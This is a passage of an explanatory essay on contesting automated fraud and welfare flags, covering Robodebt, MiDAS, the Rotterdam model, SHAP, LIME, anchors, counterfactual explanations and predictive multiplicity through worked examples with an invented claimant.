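The result of Freiesleben and colleagues doesn't help here because it assumes that the decision procedure is sound, and this one isn't. Rerunning it on verified inputs produces the $900 again. The investigator has to test the rule itself by taking payslips for a few people, working out by hand what the law entitled them to in each fortnight, and comparing the results with the rule's output.

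The choice of test cases matters because averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earned exactly $600 every fortnight. A test on workers with steady wages would have found nothing wrong. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings through a whole year. This is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the Australian tax year do not coincide.

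Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about this flaw in 2017, before the public inquiry. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The inquiry, the Robodebt Royal Commission, concluded in the summary of its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that averaging as the scheme used it neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law.

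A system's data and rules can both be faulty. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment-benefit fraud. Over two years it accused more than 40,000 people without human involvement, and an audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The system worked from incomplete data, calculated inaccurately and did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, so correcting one person's data would have fixed only the first problem.

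### Explaining a score built on a false input

Many explanation tools produce an attribution, which gives each input a share of the score but doesn't check whether the input is correct. For the invented claimant, a good tool would rank the income mismatch first, since changing that one answer takes 50 points off. This would accurately describe how the formula reached 75, but it wouldn't show that the formula had combined her address and missed appointment with a stranger's tax record.

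The tool cannot detect an error in its inputs because it works only from the inputs on file, not from the documents behind them. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change in the inputs that would have removed the flag, has the same limitation. The explanation "You would not have been flagged if your income had matched" is correct, but it does not help a claimant whose income did match.

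An explanation can do harm when it accurately reports a false input. A caseworker who sees "income mismatch" at the top of the list may take it as evidence against the claimant and look harder for hidden earnings. It makes more sense to use the list to decide which document to check first.

### What a what-if query gives away

Agencies and companies have reason to resist what-if queries, because the answers may reveal a model they want to keep secret or help fraudsters avoid a flag. Both worries are reasonable if people can ask whatever they like. Eight queries would give the claimant every score her agency's formula can produce. A model with 40 yes/no inputs has about a trillion combinations, too many to try, but a fraudster would need only 41 queries (the original file, plus one for each input changed on its own) to find every one-input change that lowers his score.

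Freiesleben and colleagues propose limiting access to a small set of relevant inputs, which the affected person specifies. They acknowledge that even this may expose proprietary information, but argue that the right to contest a decision could become meaningless without such evidence. They don't say how many queries should be allowed or measure how much proprietary information a given number of queries would reveal.

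For fraud flags, a fairly natural limit is to allow queries only for corrections that the person can document. The claimant would need one query, with J changed to 0. The agency wouldn't have to give her the new score, since the proof depends only on whether the flag disappears. She would learn that the mismatch was decisive, but nothing about the points for the other inputs. Someone with several documented errors should be able to correct them all in one query, because correcting only one may not remove the flag.

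Some information would still leak. A fraud ring could pool the answers from many accounts, or forge the documents. How much this matters depends on the input. A fraudster who learns that a recent move raises his score can delay reporting a move. A mismatch with a genuine tax record is harder to remove without declaring the income.

If the agency runs the query itself, the claimant also has to trust the answer. A court or regulator could check it by running the stored program on the corrected inputs, without showing her the formula.

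## Attribution tools and their limits

An agency whose model is too complicated to read can still explain any score by using a tool that divides the score among the inputs. The two best-known attribution tools, SHAP and LIME, work on almost any model because they only need to run it on altered versions of a person's file. Each number they produce describes only a narrow aspect of the model's behavior, but it is easy to read more into the numbers because the output looks like a list of reasons.

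### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. It compares the flagged person with a reference, which can be one person or the average of a population. Suppose the reference for the invented claimant is someone with a "no" for all three inputs, who scores 5. The claimant scores 75, so SHAP divides the 70-point difference among the three inputs.

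SHAP starts from the reference person's file, switches the answers to the claimant's one at a time, and records how much each switch adds to the score. The order matters because a file with both an address change and an income mismatch gets 30 extra points. If the address change comes first, it adds 10 points and the mismatch then adds 50. If the mismatch comes first, it adds 20 and the address change then adds 40. The missed appointment adds 10 in any position. SHAP averages over all six possible orders, so the address change gets (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points, the mismatch gets (50 + 20)/2 = 35, and the missed appointment gets 10.

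For a model with $d$ inputs, the share of input $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of inputs that leaves out $j$. The term $v(S)$ is the average score when the inputs in $S$ have the person's values and the rest come from the reference population. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. For the income mismatch, the four such sets are the empty set, the address change alone, the missed appointment alone, and both together. They contribute 20/3 + 50/6 + 20/6 + 50/3 = 35.

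The shares always add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the reference population. The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input, so software for large models usually estimates the shares from a sample of them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### The comparison changes the answer

The claimant's shares look quite different if the reference person has something in common with her.

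| Reference person | Reference score | Address change (A) | Missed appointment (M) | Income mismatch (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to everything | 5 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Has also moved house | 15 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Also has an income mismatch | 25 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

Her score is 75 in all three rows. Each row correctly explains why she scored higher than a different person, but none shows that the mismatch is false.

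The last row is the most worrying for her, because the input that holds the error gets no points. An agency could easily end up with a reference like this if it only scores people whose income already disagrees with tax records. Everyone in its reference population then has a mismatch, so the mismatch gets a share of zero in every explanation. The shares can also change when the agency updates its reference population, even if the model and the person's file stay the same. To reproduce an old explanation, an investigator therefore needs the old reference data as well as the old model.

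Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that the commonly used version of SHAP fills in missing inputs from the reference population without checking that the resulting combination makes sense. When inputs are correlated, the tool may therefore run the model on combinations that no real person could have.

Suppose the claimant's agency records every move in two databases that always agree, and the model uses both records as inputs. The model adds 10 points if both records are "yes" and none if both are "no". It would add 50 if only the first were "yes" and none if only the second were, but neither ever happens. If the claimant has moved and is compared with someone who has not, SHAP gives the first record (50 + 10)/2 = 30 points and the second (0 − 40)/2 = −20. A reviewer would conclude that the second record had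 lowered her score, although it has never lowered any real person's score. Günther and colleagues use the same mechanism to construct a case in which SHAP values carry no information about how a model treats real people.

Another version of SHAP averages only over realistic combinations of inputs. This avoids scoring people who could not exist, but it can give points to an input the model ignores. If the model used only the first database, this version would still give half the points to the second, because either record is enough to predict the score.

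### LIME and anchors

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model's output for inputs similar to one person's, using a formula simple enough to read. It works in five steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the person's file.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Find the linear formula that best fits the scores, with a fixed number of points for each input and no combinations.
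5. Report those points as the influence of each input.

Three yes/no inputs allow only eight possible files. If LIME weights all eight equally, the best-fitting formula for the claimant's system is −2.5 + 25A + 10M + 35J. Because this formula has no term for the combination of A and J, it misses all eight scores by 7.5 points. It gives the claimant 67.5 points, while the real formula gives her 75.

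If LIME instead uses only her file and the three copies that each differ from it by one answer, the formula becomes −25 + 40A + 10M + 50J. This matches all four files exactly, but it gives −15 points to someone who only missed an appointment and should score 15. The influence of her address change is 25 or 40, depending on which files count as close to hers. The person running the software decides which files count, or accepts the default.

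Ribeiro and his colleagues followed LIME with *anchors* in 2018. An anchor is a rule that the person fits and that nearly always leads to the same decision, whatever the other inputs are. The claimant's anchor is "address change and income mismatch", because everyone who fits it scores at least 65 and gets flagged. This is arguably more useful to a reviewer than a list of shares, because it shows that the missed appointment made no difference to the flag. An anchor also has a *coverage*, the proportion of the population that fits the rule, and a rule that fits only the claimant would be almost useless even though it is true.

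### When explanations disagree

LIME normally draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same file can give different weights. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, describes another kind of instability, in which two people with nearly identical files and the same prediction get very different explanations. Leonelli regards this as an unavoidable result of approximating a complicated function with a simple one. But sometimes the explanations differ because the model treats the two people differently. In the claimant's formula, an address change is worth 40 points to someone with an income mismatch and 10 to someone without one, and a good explanation should reflect that difference.

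People who use several tools also have to choose between them when the results disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the tools picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because the tools measure different things.

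The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top *k* inputs that two explanations share. For the claimant, the top two inputs are J and A in the first row of the SHAP table and J and M in the second, so feature agreement is 1/2, even though both rows come from the same tool. Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six tools, eight models and four datasets, and found that the tools often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite tool, or did not know how to decide.

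These figures are from early 2022 and describe small groups, so they are a poor guide to how often tools disagree today. But the tools disagree partly because they are designed to make different comparisons.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers control, during training, how much different tools' explanations of their model disagree. This might make the explanations less confusing but would not make them right, because two tools can agree and both mislead. Retraining also would not explain a flag that the old model produced.

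### Two impossibility results

An input's positive share may not mean that a higher value would raise the score further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that drawing this conclusion can be no better than guessing when the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its shares add up to the gap between the person's score and the reference average. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's share depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used tool, have both properties.

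Suppose a model adds up separate points for each input, and one input is the number of times a claimant has contacted the agency. The points for this input rise from 0 at no contacts to 30 at 10 contacts, then fall by 2 for each further contact, so a man with 15 contacts gets 20 points. If an attribution tool compares him with someone who never contacted the agency, it must give this input a share of 20, because the shares have to add up to the difference between the two scores. In a second model, the points rise steadily from 0, reach 20 at 15 contacts and keep rising, so his share is the same. One more contact would lower his score in the first model and raise it in the second, but he cannot tell from the share which model scored him.

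Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an explanation as someone testing two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with an input and that it falls. They measure how well the reader does in the worst case over all the models that might be in use. If the models can be as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the shares attributed to each input cannot guarantee a better result than tossing a coin without further assumptions. The worst case may be rare in practice, but the researchers also found failures on average over a range of simple models and in tests on eight standard datasets.

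A share of zero can be just as misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. The claimant's yes/no inputs are too simple for the theorem to apply, but a reader could make the same mistake with the last row of her table. Her income mismatch has a share of zero, yet removing it lowers her score by 50 points.

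Their alternative is to decide exactly what you want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. For the claimant, this is the what-if query described earlier, which needs no attribution.

Günther and colleagues studied how much an outsider can learn about a model from an explanation. For example, an adviser might know that the agency uses a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes/no questions. Once she learns the claimant's score, she can discard every tree that would have given a different score, which leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. When she then receives an explanation, she can discard every remaining tree that would have produced a different one, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

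An explanation that rules out only a few odd trees has taught her very little. Günther and colleagues therefore call it *informative* only if the second set is less complex than the first. They measure the complexity of a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ by its Rademacher complexity,

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

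Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the inputs of $n$ people drawn at random, and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. The formula measures how well the best function in the set can match the coin tosses. If the functions still consistent with the explanation can match them as well as before, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model might treat anyone else.

SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, where depth is the most questions the tree can ask about one person. When inputs are continuous numbers, a person's SHAP values depend only on the average score and the scores of files that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can put each of the $n$ other people in a small region that contains no such file, so its designer could give them almost any scores without changing her SHAP values. If the depth has a fixed limit, SHAP passes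 when $n$ is large enough, because the tree has too few regions to separate everyone this way.

That limit can be any number, so SHAP passes for trees of depth 3 and depth 50. The test gives a yes or no and does not measure how much an explanation reveals. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result therefore cannot show whether SHAP is useful for a particular real model.

One might also object that the claimant wants to know about her own score, not about how the model treats others. The paper replies that the tools compute her explanation from the model's behaviour on other files, so nobody can judge that explanation in isolation. This is a good reply for an outsider who has only the explanation, but an investigator inside the agency can run the model and has much less need to infer its behaviour.

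### When an explanation looks wrong

Sometimes an explanation contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a public German credit dataset and applied LIME to a rejected applicant. LIME gave a positive weight to the size of the loan he wanted, as if asking for more money would have improved his chances. Such a result does not prove that the refusal was a mistake.

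Freiesleben and colleagues prove that it supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose that

1. the real probability of fraud, $p$, never falls as input $k$ rises (this is the sound intuition);
2. LIME nevertheless gives $k$ a negative weight, $w_k$;
3. LIME draws its altered copies from within a distance $\epsilon$ of the person and varies each input independently; and
4. the average squared error of LIME's formula is smaller than the variance of $w_k x_k$ across those copies, where $x_k$ is the value of input $k$.

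Then the model's estimate $\hat{p}$ differs from $p$ for at least one file within $\epsilon$ of the person. If $\hat{p}$ equaled $p$ for every such file, it would never fall as $k$ rises. A falling line fits a function that never falls no better than it fits a flat function, so the line's squared error would be at least the variance in the fourth condition. The error is smaller than that, so $\hat{p}$ cannot equal $p$ for all of these files.

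The decision about the person can still be correct. In the paper's counterexample, files have a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, the real probability is $p(x) = x$, and the threshold is 0.5. The model estimates $2x$ below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ from 0.5 up. For a person at $x = 0.6$, LIME finds a slope of −2, although the real probability rises with $x$. The model is faulty, since it estimates 0.8 when her real probability is 0.6. But both numbers are above the threshold, so she gets the decision her inputs warrant, as does everyone within 0.1 of her.

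The paper reaches a similar conclusion about anchors that contradict someone's idea of a sufficient reason. These conclusions assume that the person's intuition is sound, but many intuitions are not. For example, an applicant with a very high income from unpredictable self-employment may be a worse risk than one with a fairly high income.

Nothing looks wrong in the invented claimant's case, because most people would expect an income mismatch to raise a fraud score, and every version of LIME above gives that result.

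### Deciding what to check first

Despite these results, a reviewer can use attributions to choose which records to trace first. If she traces them all, a poor ranking only slows her down, but if she stops early, she may miss records that contributed to the flag.

A ranking of inputs by influence is most helpful when there are too many to trace. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer et al., 2026) analyses a model with 315 inputs that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The city ranked age as the most influential input, the number of missed appointments third, and the number of contacts about income fifth. A reviewer working down this list would first check the date of birth, which is probably correct. It makes more sense to consider both an input's influence and its chance of being wrong,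 and to start with influential inputs that come from matched records or staff notes.

She could also rank the inputs without an attribution tool by changing each one in turn and rerunning the model, as in the earlier table of the claimant's three inputs. With 315 yes/no inputs, this would take 315 extra runs. But it could miss errors that matter only in combination, and testing every pair would take another 49,455 runs.

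Buszydlik and colleagues identify five hazards in the Rotterdam system and conclude that even perfect explanations could have reduced only two of them, the misreading of the model's results and the poor handling of complaints. Explanations would not have fixed bad data, told people how the city had selected them, or stopped it from investigating the same people repeatedly. The researchers analyzed documents and did not run a trial, so their work does not show how much explanations would have helped with those two hazards.

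### Explanations that hold for a whole region

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make explanations informative by guaranteeing that they also hold for similar people. An explanation is *locally stable*, with radius $r$ and constant $\delta$, if the explanations for any two files $x$ and $y$ within $r$ of the person's file differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$. One simple kind of explanation gives the slope of the score in each input. These slopes are uninformative without the guarantee, but the paper proves that the guarantee makes them informative if the model is smooth and its slopes have a known limit.

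A perfect anchor, which leads to the same decision for everyone who fits it, is informative for trees of any depth. The claimant's anchor is perfect, and checking it takes two runs of the formula, one with a missed appointment and one without. In a model with 40 yes/no inputs, a rule that fixes two of them leaves about 275 billion combinations of the others to check. To show that such a rule is perfect, the agency would need a mathematical proof based on the model's structure. Without one, it could only report that the rule held in every case it tried. The claimant would have to take either the proof or the report on trust unless somebody outside the agency could check it.

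### Using a simpler model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using these explanations, which she called "misleading and often wrong", and instead build models that a person can read. A decision tree of depth 3 has at most eight outcomes and fits on a page, so a reviewer can follow the three questions that led to a flag without SHAP. Findings by Günther and colleagues give her argument some support, since the explanations they studied were informative mainly for simple models, where people need them least.

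In their German credit example, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree of depth 3 classified 73% of test applicants correctly, compared with 68% for a tree of depth 16. This is weak evidence against the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, because they let the deep tree grow without limit to illustrate overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. A well-built complex model might have been more accurate than either tree.

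The totals also obscure a trade-off. The test set had 200 applicants, 140 good risks and 60 bad. The published error rates imply the following counts.

| | Good risks wrongly flagged | Bad risks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 3 | 10 of 140 | 16 of 60 | 62% |
| Tree of depth 16 | 37 of 140 | 33 of 60 | 47% |

The simple tree wrongly flagged far fewer people as risky but missed almost three-quarters of the bad risks. A different threshold might have changed this balance for either tree. An agency that says it cannot use a simple model should be able to show the same comparison on its own data, after seriously trying to build a good model of each kind.

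A simple type of model also doesn't help if it has too many inputs. Buszydlik and colleagues point out that Rotterdam's 315 inputs would have made even a logistic regression, which does little more than add up weighted inputs, impossible for most people to follow.

Leonelli objects that many organisations can no longer follow Rudin's advice, because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. That is true where the system has to read letters or case notes, but most of the flags described so far come from structured records. For text, Leonelli proposes that a language model extract the facts and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities for how each depends on the others. Experts would set up the network in advance, so that a claimant could challenge a particular step. The proposal is untested, and Leonelli considers the translation from text into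 the network's variables its most uncertain part. If the language model misread a letter about someone's earnings, the network would apply its probabilities correctly to a false input.

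## Whether a small change in the inputs or the model would remove the flag

Some flags would disappear if one input changed or if the model were retrained with slightly different settings. Showing either can help a person contest a flag, though it doesn't prove that the person is innocent.

### Searching for the nearest unflagged file

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, showed how to compute a counterfactual explanation (a small change that would have removed the flag) without looking inside the model. Their software keeps the model $f$ fixed and searches for an altered file $x'$ that is as close as possible to the person's real file $x$ but gets a chosen target score $y'$:

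$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term grows as the altered file's score moves away from the target, and $d$ measures the distance between the altered file and the real one. The software finds the best $x'$ for a given weight $\lambda$, then keeps increasing $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. The search can stop at a file that is better only than very similar files, so the researchers run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

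The invented benefit claimant's system has only eight possible files, so nobody needs to run a search. Two single changes bring her score of 75 below the threshold: removing the address change gives 35, and removing the income mismatch gives 25. Each has its own explanation:

- The system would not have flagged you if you had not moved house.
- The system would not have flagged you if your declared income had matched tax records.

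Both explanations are correct, but only the one about income points to the error. If $d$ counts changed answers, the two are tied, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them. If the agency reports only the house move, the claimant learns nothing useful, because she did move.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one type of sufficient reason. In the claimant's case, either change is sufficient to remove the flag and neither is necessary. Someone given a single explanation could easily mistake it for the only one.

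### Choosing the distance

Wachter and her co-authors tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race.

The researchers asked what each student's file would need to look like for the model to predict an average grade. With an ordinary measure of distance, the answers included a race of 0.3, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the answers included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. The search tended to change grades rather than exam scores because grades vary over a much smaller range.

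To prevent this, Wachter and colleagues suggest scaling each input by how much it varies between people:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value for input $k$ and the median value. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. With it, the explanations left every student's grades unchanged. The model would have given one Black student an average prediction if the student's exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the file had recorded the student as white. This is evidence that the model's output depended on race. The paper warns that an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

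The formula fails for the claimant's yes/no inputs. Unless exactly half the population has a "yes", the median absolute deviation of such an input is zero, so the formula divides by zero and someone has to choose another scale.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the scale is somewhat arbitrary even where the formula works. In its example, a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Suppose an applicant would get a loan with either $7,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender counts the $7,000 as 1.4 years and tells her to wait, while the competitor counts it as 0.7 years and tells her to earn more.

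Barocas and his co-authors suggest measuring distance by how hard a change would be for the person to make. This makes sense for recourse, but someone contesting a flag needs to know which records are likely to be wrong. Suppose the agency's past checks found errors in 1 in 1,000 reported house moves and 1 in 50 matched tax records. A distance based on those rates would rank the claimant's income mismatch first. The agency would have to measure its error rates, which many agencies have probably never done.

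Wachter and colleagues argue that their distance measure suits a search for mistakes in a file, provided that the mistakes are independent of each other. But the measure relies on the median absolute deviation, which reflects how much people differ, not how often records are wrong. Mistakes also aren't always independent, since attaching the wrong person's record can make several inputs false at once.

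### Assumptions about the person and the model

Barocas and colleagues identify four hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations, one of which concerns the choice of scale. The explanations also assume that changing an input corresponds to something the person can do, and that the rest of their life doesn't matter. Finally, they assume that the model stays the same, has only two outcomes, and responds to each input in a consistent direction.

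An applicant who is told to raise her income might take a better-paid job and be refused again because the new job reset her length of employment. The explanation covered only her income, so it gave her no warning of this. A model might also rate people with two to four years in a job as safer than people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could end up worse off. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree to honour its explanation for a fixed period.

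Most of these problems concern recourse, but for someone contesting a fraud flag, the bigger problem is that the agency chooses which explanation to give. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could use this power in its own interest, for instance by explaining how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. They also warn that explanations chosen because they are easy to act on can hide that a decision depended largely on race. An agency may also make this choice unintentionally, for example if its software lists tied explanations alphabetically and so puts a claimant's address before her income.

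### What a counterfactual can prove

Using the German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382. If two such similar requests deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be accepting the larger loan rather than rejecting the smaller one.

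The faulty model from their LIME example shows how this can happen. When the real probability $x$ is above the threshold of 0.5, the model estimates it as $2 - 2x$. A person whose real probability is 0.74 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is flagged, while a person at 0.76 gets 0.48 and is not. Both real probabilities are well above the threshold, so the first person's flag is warranted and the mistake is the failure to flag the second. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore conclude that a counterfactual combined with a sound intuition about similar cases proves only that the model makes an error somewhere nearby. The intuition that similar cases should be treated alike can also be unsound, since a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

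Huang and Grote think that some counterfactuals should let a person challenge a decision. They imagine that Kenji, a rejected job applicant, would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by some measure, but they argue that he should be able to use the counterfactual about race to challenge the decision. Finding such counterfactuals can take many queries. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With 10 yes/no characteristics that an employer must not use, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

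The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both argue that one counterfactual chosen by software is not enough, that finding the nearest change matters less for contestation than for recourse, and that the affected person should choose a limited number of queries. They differ mainly on what counts as an error. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the decision fits what the inputs warrant, and they set ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote also count the use of a forbidden characteristic as an error, so Kenji could have a good case under their account even if the theorem about nearby errors doesn't help him. They also want case workers to help people choose queries, because people may not realise which facts about their own lives are relevant.

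Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation can spare someone from checking tens of thousands of records for a false one. Huang and Grote reply that nothing ensures the explanation will mention the false record, so it is better to show the person her file. A reasonable compromise would be to show her the file along with every change that would remove the flag on its own. The claimant would get two explanations to check, and the agency could not choose which to give her. But a fraudster would also learn more from the full list.

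### Models that are equally good

So far the model has stayed fixed. But developers make many choices when they build one, and other reasonable choices would have produced a different model. Some choices reflect knowledge of the subject, such as the type of model. Others follow convention or are arbitrary, like the random seed that starts the training. The resulting models can be equally accurate overall and still give different answers about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers often call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. (Huang and Grote use the same name for a different problem, the many true counterfactuals that a single model can have.)

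An agency can measure predictive multiplicity for one person in four steps.

1. List the choices that the developers could defensibly have made differently.
2. Draw combinations of these choices at random, train a model with each, and keep the models that perform well enough on cases they were not trained on.
3. Run every model on the person's verified inputs.
4. Count how many flag the person.

Freiesleben and colleagues add that the agency should build the set of models without using the individual's inputs. Otherwise someone could keep training models until one gave the desired answer.

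Suppose an agency's machine-learning model flags a delivery driver whose file is correct. The agency trains 20 equally good models, and 13 of them flag him. Either his inputs warrant a flag and the 7 models that clear him are wrong, or they don't and the 13 that flag him are wrong. So at least 7 of the 20 models, or 35%, are wrong about him.

This is the whole proof of a theorem by Freiesleben and colleagues. Let $q$ be the share of all the models the agency might have built that would flag him. The share that is wrong about him is $1 - q$ if a flag is warranted and $q$ if it is not, so it is always at least

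$$\min(q,\, 1 - q)$$

The 20 models are a sample, so 35% is an estimate of this minimum. The share of all such models that would clear him could plausibly be between 15% and 59%. If the agency trained 200 models and got the same split, the range would narrow to about 28% to 42%. Small samples also tend to make the minimum look too low. If exactly half of all possible models would flag him, samples of 20 would give an average estimate of 41% instead of 50%, because chance makes most samples uneven and the minimum is always the smaller share.

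### What the 35% means

A model is "wrong" here if its decision differs from the one that the driver's inputs warrant, so 35% is not his probability of being innocent, or even a lower limit on it. The same 13 to 7 split among the models can occur with different probabilities of innocence. If 20% of people with exactly his inputs commit fraud and the threshold is 10%, as in the earlier example of 100 people with identical inputs, a flag is warranted and the 7 models that don't flag him are wrong, but he still has an 80% chance of being innocent. If only 5% of such people commit fraud, the flag is unwarranted, the 13 models that flag him are wrong, and his chance of being innocent is 95%.

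The 35% is a minimum error rate for the way the agency builds models, before anyone knows which model it will use. It is not the probability that his flag is unwarranted. Once the agency's model has flagged him, the flag is unwarranted only if the 13 models that flagged him are wrong, and counting them does not show how likely that is. Freiesleben and colleagues treat predictive multiplicity as possible grounds for reversing a decision, unless the agency has good reason to think its own model is better than the others. This seems too strong for a split of 13 to 7, but the split is a good reason to review the flag.

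The theorem also assumes that the person's inputs are accurate. If they are not, the counting still works, because there is still only one warranted answer, but the result could be badly misleading. For example, if all 20 models flagged the benefit claimant because her file contained the other person's tax record, the minimum would be zero, although her true inputs do not warrant a flag. Models can also agree because they share a flaw in their training data, such as staff decisions that wrongly treated honest people as fraudsters.

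The models' scores are more informative than their votes. If the driver's 20 estimates all lie between 9% and 11%, he is a borderline case at a threshold of 10%, and small differences between models determine whether he is flagged. If they range from 1% to 60%, the data probably contain too little information about people like him, and he has a stronger argument that the agency should not rely on any of the models.

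### How much real models disagree

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. RisCanvi combines 43 inputs to rate each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. Staff use the rating in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole. Singh and Castillo collected data on 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 39% of which were counted as cases of reoffending. They then built scoring formulas that add up whole-number points, much like the claimant's. Formulas with similar accuracy gave the same prediction substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case.

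If models are wrong 30% of the time on average, two of them drawn at random can disagree in up to 42% of cases. When a share $s$ of the models is wrong about a person, two random models give that person different answers with probability $2s(1 - s)$. Disagreement is greatest when, for each person, 30% of the models are wrong, which gives $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If all the models are wrong about the same people, they never disagree, though they are still wrong 30% of the time.

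The Catalan result is only partly reassuring, because disagreement can be well below the worst case and still affect many people. In this example, a disagreement rate of 20% would be less than half the maximum. Singh and Castillo also studied only one family of simple formulas, and a mixture of different model types might produce more disagreement.

The two decision trees from the German credit example also show roughly how much a change of model can affect who is flagged. The tree of depth 3 flagged 26 of the 200 test applicants and the tree of depth 16 flagged 70, so the trees classified at least 44 applicants (22%) differently. The trees were not equally accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how often equally good models disagree.

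### Who chooses the other models

The 35% figure is only as credible as the selection of models used to calculate it. An agency that wants to show agreement could train 20 models that differ only in their random seed, and a claimant's lawyer who wants to show disagreement could include weaker models.

Singh and Castillo give a common definition of the set of models to compare, which includes every model of a chosen type whose error rate is within a fixed margin of the best model's. Widening the margin lets in more models and can increase disagreement among them. Freiesleben and colleagues instead include models that come from the same selection process, so that each reflects what the developers knew about the subject. Their definition is harder to manipulate if the developers documented the process, but someone still has to decide which of the developers' choices could defensibly have been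 different. An agency could make its list of such choices more credible by publishing it before anyone complains.

The amount of test data also limits how precisely an agency can compare models. With 200 test cases and an accuracy of about 70%, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about three percentage points. An agency may therefore believe that its model is the best when many others could be just as accurate. It can choose among these models for other reasons. Singh and Castillo, for example, looked for models with smaller differences in error rates between groups, and required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's score.

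Retraining also costs money. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that every model in the set would have to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability. They answer that if an agency can't provide such evidence, perhaps it should not automate the decision. The agency can reduce the cost by building one set for each version of its model and using it for everybody. Checking the driver's complaint would then take 20 runs and no retraining. For very large models, training even one more may be too expensive.

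### What to do when models split

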